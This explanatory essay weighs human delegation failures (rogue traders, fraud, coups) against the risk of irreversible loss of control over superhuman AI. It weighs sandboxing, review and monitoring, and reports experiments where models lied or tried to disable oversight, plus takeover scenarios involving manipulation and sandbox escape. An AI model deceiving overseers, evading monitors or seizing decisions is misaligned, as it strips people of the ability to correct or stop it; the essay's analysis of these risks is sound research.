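# Survivable failures in human delegation and irreversible failures in controlling superhuman AI

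## What is being claimed about human delegation and AI?

Delegation means giving a task or power to someone who acts on one's behalf. Shareholders delegate to executives, governments to armies, and car owners to mechanics. The person delegated to often knows more about the matter than the person delegating, and people keep delegating despite frauds, rogue traders and coups. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this as evidence that people could also control AI systems more capable than themselves. Others reply that people can rely on one another in this way only because society survives the failures, and that a failure with a sufficiently capable AI system might leave nobody able to recover.

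### A bank and its trader

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses made by one employee, Nick Leeson, who had run its futures-trading subsidiary in Singapore since 1992. As the Reserve Bank of Australia explains in *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings authorised Leeson to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. His superiors thought this was low-risk because it didn't involve betting on whether the market would rise or fall. For two and a half years he made such bets anyway, on Japanese shares and government bonds, and hid the losses in secret accounts.

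Leeson's managers in London were badly placed to notice what he was doing. In *Euromoney*'s *Why Barings was doomed*, a former employee complained of an "unworkable situation" in which merchant bankers were responsible for overseeing equity traders. Managers acknowledged at one point that Leeson's supposedly safe trades brought in over 60 per cent of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives business, but did not question this until too late. They also kept sending him money. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the bank was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral (Hansard, 1995). Leeson's hidden losses passed £200 million by the end of 1994 and reached £827 million two months later. Closing out his positions brought the total to £927 million, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

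In economists' terms, Barings was the principal, the person or body that hands a task or a power to someone else. Leeson was the agent, the person or system that acts on the principal's behalf. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, traces the trouble in such relationships to conflicting aims combined with unequal information. He cites the economists Laffont and Martimort's result that if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, even where their aims conflicted. At Barings, Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office that processed its paperwork, so he could doctor the records of his own trades. The bank's internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but Barings did not act on their advice.

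The official inquiry into Barings blamed people who had failed to do their jobs, rather than concluding that Leeson's business was too complex for his superiors to follow. His superiors were not experts, but they had adequate means of controlling him and neglected them, so Barings is a poor example of an agent too clever to supervise.

The losses ended Barings as an independent bank, and a number of investors lost money, but the institutions around the bank survived. The Dutch group ING took over the business, and the government spent no public money on a rescue. The managers responsible left, as did the Bank of England official most responsible for supervising Barings. The Bank of England accepted all 17 recommendations the inquiry made to it. By July, Leeson was in a European prison awaiting extradition to Singapore.

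This was a recoverable failure, meaning that someone could still stop the agent, repair the damage and change the arrangement afterward. A failure is irreversible if nobody at all can do these things, since a failure can be final for one party and leave others free to act. NASA's loss of its Mars Observer probe in 1993, for example, ended that mission but not humanity's exploration of Mars. The argument about AI concerns failures that would be irreversible for humanity as a whole.

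A control record is the history of how often an arrangement for controlling an agent has held or failed. Human delegation has a very long control record, and Barings is one entry in it.

### The reassuring argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, has said in interviews, including those with Ben Lazarus and Hejuan Zhao (2025), that the only case he knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Much of the present dispute goes back to this remark. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, calls it arguably incorrect, since people already have some control over nation states and large corporations, which can do things no individual could. Yann LeCun, another pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a post reported by The Decoder that intelligence should not be equated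 with dominance, since the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss. He has also predicted, according to Entrepreneur, that people will be the bosses of superintelligent systems and will enjoy having such capable staff.

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Less capable principals often control more capable agents.
2. These arrangements work on the whole. Some agents cheat, but principals gain more by delegating than they lose.
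3. AI agents, including superhuman ones, are similar enough to human agents for the same methods to work on them.
4. So people can expect control of superhuman AI to work on the whole.

Advocates often leave the claim of similarity unstated, though the conclusion does not follow without it. The argument also depends on the meaning of "superhuman", which in this dispute describes an AI system, or a group of them, more capable than people at nearly every task that matters for gaining and keeping power. Present systems fall short of that. In April 2026 LeCun, a persistent critic of language models, told an audience at Brown University that they were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, 2026). Even the writers who most fear superhuman AI are warning about "possible future" systems, as Kraus (2025) put it in a review of their book.

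The definition also makes it harder to say that less capable principals control more capable agents. Leeson knew more than his superiors about futures and about what he had done with their money, but he had less money than the banking system and no power to resist arrest. Most human agents likewise know more than their principal in one field but are far weaker than the institutions that back the principal. An army better supports the reassuring side, since it could overpower the government it serves and usually does not. So do Bowkis's states and corporations, although he concedes that people have controlled these only by getting a similarly powerful body to apply rewards and penalties, as when states impose sanctions on one another or the European Union legislates against social media companies.

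### Lee's careful version

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, defends the claim of similarity in some detail in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He starts from a warning by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that companies, governments and militaries may have to reduce human checking of AI decisions or lose out to rivals that do. Lee had met a small version of the problem himself when Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on the user's computer, kept asking for his permission. He often did not understand the requests, grew tired of them, and began approving whole classes of command in advance.

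Lee answers that step-by-step approval is only one way to supervise, and not a very good one. Organisations also limit what a worker can access. A new employee gets a key to one office and a login for the files the job requires. Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege, and Lee thinks it works better for AI agents than for people. A firm can make a separate copy of the agent for each task, put it in a sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer) with only the information it needs, and delete the copy if the result is unsatisfactory.

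The agent's work can then go through the checks that programmers designed to catch each other's mistakes. Automatic tests catch some errors, an experienced developer reviews the change, the firm releases it to perhaps one per cent of users first, and a log of every edit lets anyone undo a bad one. Lee finds looser versions of these checks in factories, lawsuits and clinical trials, where other people criticise a proposal before anyone acts on it. An AI agent might one day draw a perfect factory blueprint in five minutes, but building the factory would still take months, so a week of review would add little to the total time.

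That is also why he doubts that competition will force people to abandon review. Banks and hospitals could already work faster with less oversight, but they keep it because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the extra speed would help. He is also not much moved by experiments in which AI models lied to users or tried to disable their oversight mechanisms. He accepts the results but notes that the researchers had to give the models conflicting goals to get them, and he replies that organisations have long experience of supervising people capable of scheming.

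"Some organizations will of course fail to adequately supervise their AI agents," Lee writes, but he expects people to adapt by trial and error, as they have with other technologies. He denies only that delegating work to AI agents starts a slide towards AI takeover. His argument is about gradual delegation. He sets aside the scenario in which one system rapidly becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity, because he does not "really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence".

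This is a large restriction, and Lee admits it only at the end. His methods look sound for agents of roughly the present kind, used by organisations that apply them. Anyone who cites the essay as grounds for confidence about superhuman AI is claiming more than Lee does. One of his readers objected in a comment that a sandbox holds only an AI that cannot hack its way out, and that human approval protects only against an AI that cannot persuade the approver. The economist Robin Hanson, unlike Lee, extends the reassurance to much more capable agents, arguing in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the economic literature has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome.

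### The reply

Critics can grant that people delegate successfully to experts, and that sandboxes and reviews are useful. Their argument starts from the failures:

1. Human arrangements for controlling agents fail regularly.
2. Societies tolerate these failures because other people remain to absorb the loss, punish those responsible and rebuild.
3. A failure of control over superhuman AI may leave nobody able to do these things.
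4. So a good average over human cases is the wrong evidence for deciding whether to rely on controlling superhuman AI.

Barings fits the first half well, because the controls failed and ING, the courts and the Bank of England were there afterwards. According to the reply, nobody would play their part after a loss of control over superhuman AI, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the system. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, from AI Impacts, describes one route to that outcome. In it, people hand most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and the systems acquire others that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations, until people no longer determine what happens. The researcher Paul Christiano, in a passage that Hanson quotes to dispute it, expects a point at which "we could not recover from a correlated automation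 failure", meaning many automated systems going wrong together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that humanity would get only one try, and defends this with engineering and military cases in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

In an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references do not help much, because a dishonest candidate can do well in all of them. Most of the difficulty comes from Cotra's condition that the child has no adult allies. Real child heirs have had courts and guardians, who could catch a thieving manager even when the child could not. On this view, all of humanity is in the child's position when dealing with a superhuman AI.

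The two arguments conflict most directly over Lee's reliance on trial and error. Trial and error is good advice when errors are recoverable, as they are in most of his examples, such as a buggy release, a bad blueprint or a deleted file. It does not help with an error that prevents another trial. Lee and his critics disagree mainly about whether delegating to AI could lead to such an error.

### How often, how much, and whether anyone can recover

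The claim that delegation "works on the whole" combines three things: how often control fails, how large the worst loss is, and whether anyone can recover afterwards. The Reserve Bank of Australia judged that Barings might have survived Leeson's losses if it had discovered them at the end of 1994. By late February 1995, under the same neglected controls, he had lost more than twice the bank's capital, with a quarter of the gross losses falling on a single day. Discovery at either date would count as one control failure. The size of the loss also did not determine whether recovery was possible. Barings could not survive the £927 million loss, but the financial system could, because there was a buyer with enough money.

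The average loss per delegation depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. It does not reflect whether people can recover from a loss, unless the person calculating it assigns an enormous value to a loss that ends all further delegation. Both sides can therefore cite true facts without addressing each other's claims. Control over superhuman AI might fail very rarely, but a single failure might be final. It might also fail often in ways that people can always correct.

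The disagreement is partly factual. Historians and regulators can count frauds and coups, though they will miss undetected ones, and they can examine who repaired the damage. Whether human delegation works on the whole is partly a value judgement, because it requires weighing the investors who lost money at Barings against everyone who delegates without incident.

Whether AI agents are similar enough to human ones, and whether a failure would be irreversible, are questions of probability about events that have not happened, so the evidence is indirect. AI Impacts sets out the argument for loss of control and gives as its key counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't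 solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Both observations are about systems that people can still switch off, so they are some evidence about the near future but weaker evidence about fully superhuman AI.

The remaining question is how small the chance of an irreversible failure must be for AI's potential benefits to justify accepting it. Bowkis thinks that people already control superhuman entities in some sense, but still considers the threat from a highly capable AI with the wrong aims so great that "even a small failure rate is a cause for serious concern". Two people could agree on the odds of such a failure and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

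## How often does human delegation fail, and why does society recover?

Both sides of the argument cite the record of how well people control those they delegate to. Researchers, regulators and courts have documented three kinds of failure in some detail: employees who steal from their employers, traders who gamble with their bank's money, and soldiers who overthrow the government they serve. These can't be combined into one failure rate because, although political scientists can calculate how many coups happen per country per year, nobody knows how many frauds go unnoticed. We can learn more from the cases about how much damage the failures did and who was left to repair it.

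### Employees who steal

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected its members' cases since 1996. ACFE's latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 frauds by people who misused their employer's resources to enrich themselves. Members investigated these cases in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, but the average was $1,457,000 because a fifth of the frauds cost $1 million or more.

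The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. In 89 per cent of cases the perpetrators tried to conceal the fraud, most often by forging documents. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the schemes, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the second most common means of detection. Over half of the tips came from other employees and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Employers could therefore often learn of a fraud without understanding the agent's work as well as the agent did, but they relied on someone close to it noticing and telling them.

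Fraud losses rise steeply with rank. Frauds by ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000 and lasted eight months, while those by owners and executives caused a loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months. Owners and executives control more money and can overrule the checks meant to catch them. ACFE attributes more than half of all the frauds to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. This suggests that the damage an agent can do depends heavily on how much power the principal has handed over, which matters for any plan to delegate more to AI.

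ACFE's best-known figure, that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year, is an estimate by fraud investigators that nobody has measured. Applied to world output in 2024, it comes to more than $5.5 trillion. The cases in the study add up to about $3.4 billion, less than a thousandth of that. The true figure could be well below 5 per cent, since investigators may overestimate how common fraud is, or it could be higher.

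The sample has other limits. Members choose which cases to submit, and 43 per cent of those with a known region came from the United States and Canada. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody has detected, so the usual time to detection may be longer than 12 months. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about fraud. Among those that did not report a fraud to the police, 35 per cent cited fear of bad publicity.

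The response to detected cases is reassuring. Employers dismissed 68 per cent of the perpetrators and referred 54 per cent of the cases to law enforcement, and 72 per cent of those referrals led to a conviction. Four in five of the organisations changed their controls afterwards. The median time to detection fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 months in the 2022 edition, but has not fallen since. Timothy B. Lee expects roughly this kind of trial and error with AI agents.

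### Traders who gamble with the bank

Rogue trading has no public register like ACFE's. The famous cases came to light because they were too large to hide, so they cannot show how often traders break their limits. They do show how much damage rogue trading can do at one bank, and official inquiries and trials have established the main facts.

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, was supposed to buy one set of contracts and sell a nearly identical set, much as Nick Leeson was at Barings. Instead he left one side out and entered fictitious trades to make the books look balanced. The bank's inspectors traced the first of these to 2005. By January 2008 he had bet about €50 billion on European share indices, more than the bank's stock market value. His trades had set off more than 70 internal alerts, and staff had repeatedly accepted his explanations.

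When managers finally understood the position, they sold it over three days in a falling market and lost €4.9 billion. The bank's shareholders bore most of the loss, and the bank raised €5.5 billion in new capital from investors. The French banking regulator fined the bank €4 million. In 2010 a Paris court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the entire €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the prison sentence but overturned the damages, and in 2016 an appeal court reduced them to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

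Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS, also used fictitious trades to hide bets on share indices. Prosecutors traced his concealment to 2008. It ended in September 2011, when he confessed in an email after accountants questioned his trades. UBS lost about $2.3 billion, and prosecutors said he had at one point put almost $12 billion at risk. A jury convicted him of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million for weak controls, and the bank's chief executive resigned.

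| Bank | Loss | Rough share of the bank's capital | Time hidden | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings (1995) | £927 million | 265 per cent | About two and a half years | Its owners and some of its lenders |
| Société Générale (2008) | €4.9 billion | 18 per cent | Up to three years | Its shareholders |
| UBS (2011) | $2.3 billion | 4 per cent | Up to three years | Its shareholders |

Three cases are too few to show that banks were learning, even though each loss was a smaller share of the bank's capital than the last. UBS was also much larger than Barings, so the same loss would have hurt it less. Kerviel and Adoboli hid their trades for as long as Leeson had, more than a decade after the Barings inquiry explained how he did it. Like Leeson, both knew how their bank checked trades because they had worked in the offices that did the checking before they became traders.

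Barings was the only one of the three banks that did not survive. The principal's survival and society's survival depend on different things. A bank survives a rogue trader if it has enough capital, while the financial system survives if other institutions can take over the failed bank's business and its debts do not cause them to fail too. ING bought Barings for £1, which was a disaster for Barings' owners but had little effect on people who wanted to trade futures.

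### Soldiers who take the state

Armies could overpower the governments they serve, and sometimes they do. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts how often armies and other insiders have tried. It defines a coup attempt as an open, illegal effort by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters then hold power for at least seven days.

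Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, which gave 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. They then checked the 1,259 events whose dates were in doubt against newspapers and archives, and rejected about 810. In 171 of these they could not confirm that anything had happened. In 167 there was no open challenge to the leader, and in another 153 the attackers were rebels from outside the state. They left out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

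They also excluded 52 "self-coups", in which a leader already in office seizes powers illegally. That is reasonable for a study of how leaders lose office, but a record of how well people control their agents should include self-coups, because a president who abolishes the constitution is an agent who has turned against the voters.

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. A later tally of their data lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), that is an attempt in about 4 per cent of country-years and a successful coup in about 2 per cent. But eleven countries account for nearly a third of the attempts, with 23 in Bolivia alone, and many countries have had none.

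A "successful" coup in this dataset is a complete failure of control. An unsuccessful one is a partial failure, since some soldiers turned on the government but others stopped them. So the figures suggest that governments avoid an open contest in the great majority of years, but lose about half of those that occur. Advocates of the reassuring argument can point to how rare open contests are, and its critics to how often governments lose them.

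### Coups since 2020

Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s. GZERO Media (2023) reported that by July 2023 they had become less common and less successful worldwide, partly because the superpowers lost interest in backing them after the Cold War. The recent wave in Africa runs against this trend. Noon Post, using Powell and Thyne's data, reported about one successful coup a year in the decade before 2021, but in 2021 there were four in Africa and one in Myanmar.

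In a December 2025 allAfrica article, Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020, with two each in Mali and Burkina Faso and one each in Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Niger, Sudan, Chad, Madagascar and Gabon. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought for hours against forces loyal to the junta that had ruled since 2023, and lost. Powell and Thyne provisionally added this coup attempt to their dataset the same day, and warned that larger updates would soon bring substantial revisions.

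Failed coups are harder to count than successful ones. Ben Hammou and Powell counted five in Africa between 2020 and December 2025, the last of them in Benin that month. But according to Index on Censorship, Powell had earlier named five for 2021 to 2023 alone, and ADF Magazine lists another in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024. With Benin, that makes seven. Depending on which count is right, between 61 and 69 per cent of African coup attempts in this period succeeded, compared with a long-run average of about half. These percentages would be too high if some failures were missed, since a failed mutiny may never be reported.

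The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, made up of 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of the events if conspiracies are left out, and in 41 per cent if they are included. In both datasets, about half of serious attempts to overthrow a government succeeded.

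### What became of the rulers and the countries

Deposed rulers have fared differently. Niger's Presidential Guard, commanded by General Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. The junta was still holding Bazoum captive three years later, according to Antena 3's *Haos în Niger* (2026). Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau lost power in a coup on 26 November 2025, the day before officials were due to publish provisional election results, and went into exile in Morocco. According to Africanews' *Guinée-Bissau : un officier proche de l'ex-président Embalo limogé* (2026), many observers suspected that he had staged the coup himself to avoid losing the election, which he denies.

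All of these countries still exist, but many of their people are worse off. Tchiani justified his coup by saying that Bazoum had failed to stop jihadist violence. Ben Hammou reports in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that security has deteriorated since then, with nearly 2,000 civilian and military casualties in 2025 alone. Niger's junta has dissolved the political parties and extended military rule to at least 2030. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that Mali's junta banned parties in 2025 and gave its leader a renewable five-year term without elections. Burkina Faso's rulers dissolved all parties in January 2026.

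Some coups have led to better government, at least for a time. The officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from running for office, though another coup followed in 2008. Soldiers in Niger overthrew a president in 2010, and the country then elected an opposition leader.

Many citizens do not see coups as betrayals. Ben Hammou and Powell cite surveys by Afrobarometer, a polling network, in which support for army rule in Benin rose from under 11 per cent in the round ending in 2013 to about a third in the latest round. In Madagascar in 2024, over 60 per cent of people thought the armed forces could legitimately remove leaders who abuse power. Soldiers there ousted the president in 2025 after a mass uprising by young people. If the army's real principal is the public, some coups might count as one agent protecting the principal from another. But the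 public cannot easily take power back from soldiers who want to keep it, and soldiers who have seized power since 2020 have mostly kept it.

### Four conditions of recovery

Someone recovered from nearly all of these failures, even where the original principal did not. Four conditions account for much of this:

1. The agent's reach is limited, so the failure leaves many people and institutions untouched.
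2. Someone outside the agent's control can still stop it and punish it.
3. Failures are mostly independent of one another, so that most agents go on doing their jobs while a few do not.
4. People can rebuild what the failure destroyed.

Shared values and mutual dependence also restrain human agents, since most soldiers and clerks care about the people they serve and need their cooperation. The four conditions explain what happens when that restraint fails. None of them is guaranteed, and in some of the cases above one of them nearly failed. Critics of the reassuring argument doubt that any of them would hold for superhuman AI.

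**Limited reach.** Leeson could lose Barings' capital and the money others had lent it, but not ING's. Most employees in ACFE's study could reach even less, which is why their median theft was only $50,000. Kerviel could reach much more, because the bank's name let him build a position worth nearly twice its capital. While Société Générale was selling the position, each further 10 per cent fall in share prices would have cost it roughly another €5 billion. This was in January 2008, when banks were already losing confidence in one another, two months before the American investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. If a large French bank had failed then, the damage could have spread far beyond its own shareholders. Société Générale avoided failure because it had enough capital and found the position in time, not because of its controls.

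**Someone outside can intervene.** In December 2025 soldiers announced on Benin's state television that they had taken power. The government regained control a day later. The Soufan Center's *Putschists in West Africa* (2025) explains that loyal troops stopped the coup together with a Nigerian-led regional force from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Although the plotters could overpower their own president, they could not defeat the Nigerian air force.

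Niger shows how this protection can weaken. ECOWAS threatened to use force after the 2023 coup but never did, and Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the organisation in January 2025. When young soldiers rebelled in Niamey in August 2026, Russia's Africa Corps supported the junta from the air and on the ground, according to AP (2026). With political parties gone, the most plausible people to remove Tchiani are other soldiers. Other states could still act if they wanted to, so the condition has not failed completely. But outsiders who could stop the agent offer little protection if they are unwilling to do so or have taken the agent's side.

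International punishment has been weak elsewhere too. The African Union bars coup leaders from standing in elections, yet those in Chad and Gabon consolidated their power by standing and faced almost no consequences. Ben Hammou and Powell think would-be plotters have noticed.

Fraud at one company is usually largely independent of fraud at another, so auditors, police and courts can deal with the cases one at a time. Within a company, collusion removes this independence. ACFE found a median loss of $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did, because people who should have been checking each other were working together.

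Researchers disagree about whether coups are independent of one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that plotters draw mainly on their own country's history, and that coups cluster because neighbouring countries share problems such as insurgencies and weak states. Michael Miller and colleagues at George Washington University also argue that plotters pay more attention to conditions at home than to foreign coups. Ben Hammou and Powell think that plotters do copy one another, but slowly. After the Free Officers overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, imitators took power in Iraq six years later and in Yemen, Libya and Sudan in the 1960s. In their view, this copying does not show up in statistical studies because these usually cover only the next one to three years. They add that governments also learn from foreign coups, which can cancel out some of the copying. Jordan and Saudi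 Arabia, for example, uncovered several plots in the same period.

Whether coups spread by imitation or share a cause hardly matters for recovery, because they are not independent in either case. A cluster of failures can also remove the outsiders who might have corrected them. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, juntas now rule Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and they have formed an alliance with a joint military force headquartered at Niamey's airport. Each country might once have pressed its neighbours to restore civilian rule, but now each junta has reasons to protect the others. The wave has stopped well short of the whole region, however, and Nigeria remained able and willing to intervene in Benin.

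Money is among the easiest things to replace. Société Générale raised new capital within weeks, and UBS absorbed Adoboli's losses out of a single year's earnings. Organisations can also replace bad controls and dismiss bad managers. But nobody can undo the deaths in Niger. Powell and Thyne mention a 1975 coup in Bangladesh that set off 25 years of violence.

Political institutions are somewhere in between. Guinea-Bissau's junta promised elections for 6 December 2026 to restore civilian rule. In October the electoral commission announced that the conditions for holding them did not exist. By then a referendum had approved a new constitution that greatly strengthens the presidency, and the authorities were purging the former president's allies from the army, the government and the civil service, according to PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau*. The country can still hold elections one day, but each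 of these changes makes it harder for elections to restore what the coup removed.

### Polities that ended

Modern coups rarely end the state, but states have seldom disappeared since 1950, so a dataset that starts then is too easy a test of whether society survives failures of delegation. A harder test is needed. Regents have also turned on the rulers they governed for, but soldiers provide the clearest examples of an agent ending an entire political order.

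The Ayyubid dynasty, founded by Saladin, ruled Egypt in the early thirteenth century. Its sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on mamluks, slave soldiers whom he bought as boys, mostly from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Boys without family or land in Egypt were supposed to be loyal to the master who had trained and promoted them. Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading the country. His mamluks helped to defeat the invasion, and in May 1250 they murdered his son and heir, Turanshah. One of their commanders, Aybak, soon became sultan.

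The dynasty lost Egypt for good, though its princes held most of Muslim Syria for another ten years, until the Mongols invaded. But the Egyptian state survived and in some ways grew stronger. Under Sultan Qutuz, the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army in 1260, and they ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Farmers, merchants and judges carried on under the new rulers, and most of them had never had any say in who governed them. The Mamluks did not solve the problem of soldiers overthrowing their rulers. Later in 1260, Qutuz's own officers killed him, and their leader, Baybars, took the throne.

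In 476 the army in Italy consisted largely of recruits from beyond the old Roman frontier. According to the sixth-century historian Procopius, they demanded a third of the land of Italy. Orestes, the general who governed for his young son, the emperor Romulus Augustulus, refused. The soldiers then made one of their officers, Odoacer, king. Odoacer had Orestes killed and deposed Romulus, but spared the boy's life and gave him a pension. He named no new emperor, and the imperial regalia went to Zeno, the eastern emperor in Constantinople.

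In this case, the office of western emperor did not survive. No western emperor of the old line ruled from Italy again, and people have used 476 ever since as the date of the empire's fall in the west. Daily life changed much less at first. The Senate went on meeting, Romans went on serving as consuls, and Odoacer governed through Roman officials until a rival king, Theodoric, killed him in 493. Historians still argue about how much 476 mattered, since the western government had already lost Africa, Britain and much of Gaul and Spain. Italy's worst destruction came later, in the war that the eastern empire began in 535 to recover it.

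Society survived in both cases in the sense that most people lived through the takeover and some government went on functioning. But the principal did not survive, and the old arrangement never came back. Turanshah was dead, and nobody could restore his dynasty to Egypt or put another emperor in Romulus's place. The populations recovered to the extent that they kept their farms and courts, but they had no way of choosing different rulers. The Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years, until a foreign conqueror removed them and kept the country for himself.

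A count of surviving societies leaves out the Ayyubids' loss, so the human record is less reassuring than it seems. These cases also give critics only limited support, because in both, people outside the soldiers' control went on living and governing themselves, including an emperor in Constantinople and the Ottomans' ancestors in Anatolia. No human agent has ever had enough reach to leave no one in that position.

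## Does the economics of delegation predict only modest losses from cleverer agents?

A long record of frauds and rogue trades is consistent with economic theory, in which a sensible principal lets some failures happen because preventing the last few would cost more than they do. The economist Robin Hanson argues from this theory that cleverer agents, including AI systems, should cause only limited losses. His critics reply that economists have mostly studied principals who are as clever as their agents and can rely on courts to punish cheating.

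### Why a sensible principal tolerates some fraud

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors do not watch over other people's money as anxiously as their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the resulting agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and a "residual loss", which remains because the agent still doesn't decide exactly as the principal would wish. Monitoring includes budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as audits.

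Jensen and Meckling work out the residual loss for a principal who monitors as much as is worthwhile. Barings ignored its own auditors, so it lost far more than the theory predicts. Even a well-run company's managers will fall short of the greatest possible profit, but the company can still be efficient, because closing the gap would cost more than it brought in.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, applies similar reasoning to a whole society, asking how many offences it should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. Crime does harm, but catching and punishing criminals uses up resources. In the United States in 1965, according to official figures Becker cites, crimes cost about $15 billion and fighting them cost about $6 billion. Spending more on police would have reduced the first figure and raised the second. Society's total loss is therefore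 lowest at what Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes as an optimal amount of crime.

Finding that point requires putting a price on every harm. Becker notes that the official figures measured the cost of a murder by the victim's lost earnings and left out the value people place on life itself.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer puts a manager in charge of $1 million. If the employer spends *m* thousand dollars on monitoring, the chance that the manager steals the money is 0.10/(1 + *m*). With no monitoring the chance is 10 per cent, and each further thousand dollars reduces it by less than the one before. The employer wants to minimise the expected cost, which is the monitoring bill plus the chance of theft multiplied by the money at stake.

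| Spent on monitoring | Chance of fraud | Expected cost with $1 million at stake | Expected cost with $100 million at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| $9,000 | 1% | $19,000 | $1,009,000 |
| $99,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $199,000 |
| $999,000 | 0.01% | $999,100 | $1,009,000 |

With $1 million at stake, the cheapest choice is *m* = 9, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of fraud. Spending $99,000 on monitoring would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, but the employer's overall cost would be the same as with no monitoring. With $100 million at stake, the cheapest choice is *m* = 99, which leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of fraud.

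If an employer spends *m* thousand dollars on monitoring with *S* thousand dollars at stake, the expected cost in thousands of dollars is *m* + 0.10*S*/(1 + *m*), which is lowest when 1 + *m* equals the square root of 0.10*S*. The optimal chance of fraud therefore falls slowly as the stake grows. An employer would aim for one in a million only with about $100 trillion at stake, roughly a year of world output, and would then spend about $100 million on monitoring. The optimal chance is never zero if the possible loss is finite.

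The formula for the chance of fraud is invented, but any formula would give the same kind of answer if each extra dollar reduced that chance by less than the last and no finite sum eliminated it. The answer also depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the principal can absorb the loss. A firm with a thousand such managers, each in charge of $1 million, should expect about ten thefts and can budget for them. An employer whose entire fortune is the $1 million has a 1 per cent chance of ruin, yet spending $9,000 is still the cheapest choice by this method, which uses only average costs.

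The principal also has to bear the loss. Suppose the manager could do $100 million of damage to other people, but the employer would go bankrupt after losing $1 million. The employer would still spend $9,000, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of the damage, when damage that large justifies spending enough to cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical model of markets in which AI systems act for people, assigns every agency cost to the person the AI serves. That keeps the theory simple, but it leaves out the people who would bear most of the losses from a large AI failure.

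The second assumption is that more monitoring lowers the chance of fraud. Suppose there is an extra 1 per cent chance that the manager can fool any audit the employer could buy. The best amount of monitoring to buy doesn't change, because no spending affects that 1 per cent. But with $100 million at stake, the expected loss from fraud rises from $100,000 to $1.1 million. The employer can reduce that loss substantially only by handing over less money or by not delegating.

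There are reasons to expect such a floor with very capable agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a principal chooses an agent for its specialised knowledge, and so can never check its work completely. Kolt adds that AI agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists deception among the behaviours that could stop a principal from monitoring an AI agent reliably.

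People can also monitor software in ways they can't monitor employees, for example by logging everything it does or running it in a sandbox, as Timothy B. Lee recommends. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, which could keep up with the speed and scale of the agents they watch but might fail in the same ways. So the floor may be very low for present systems, but nobody has measured it for superhuman ones.

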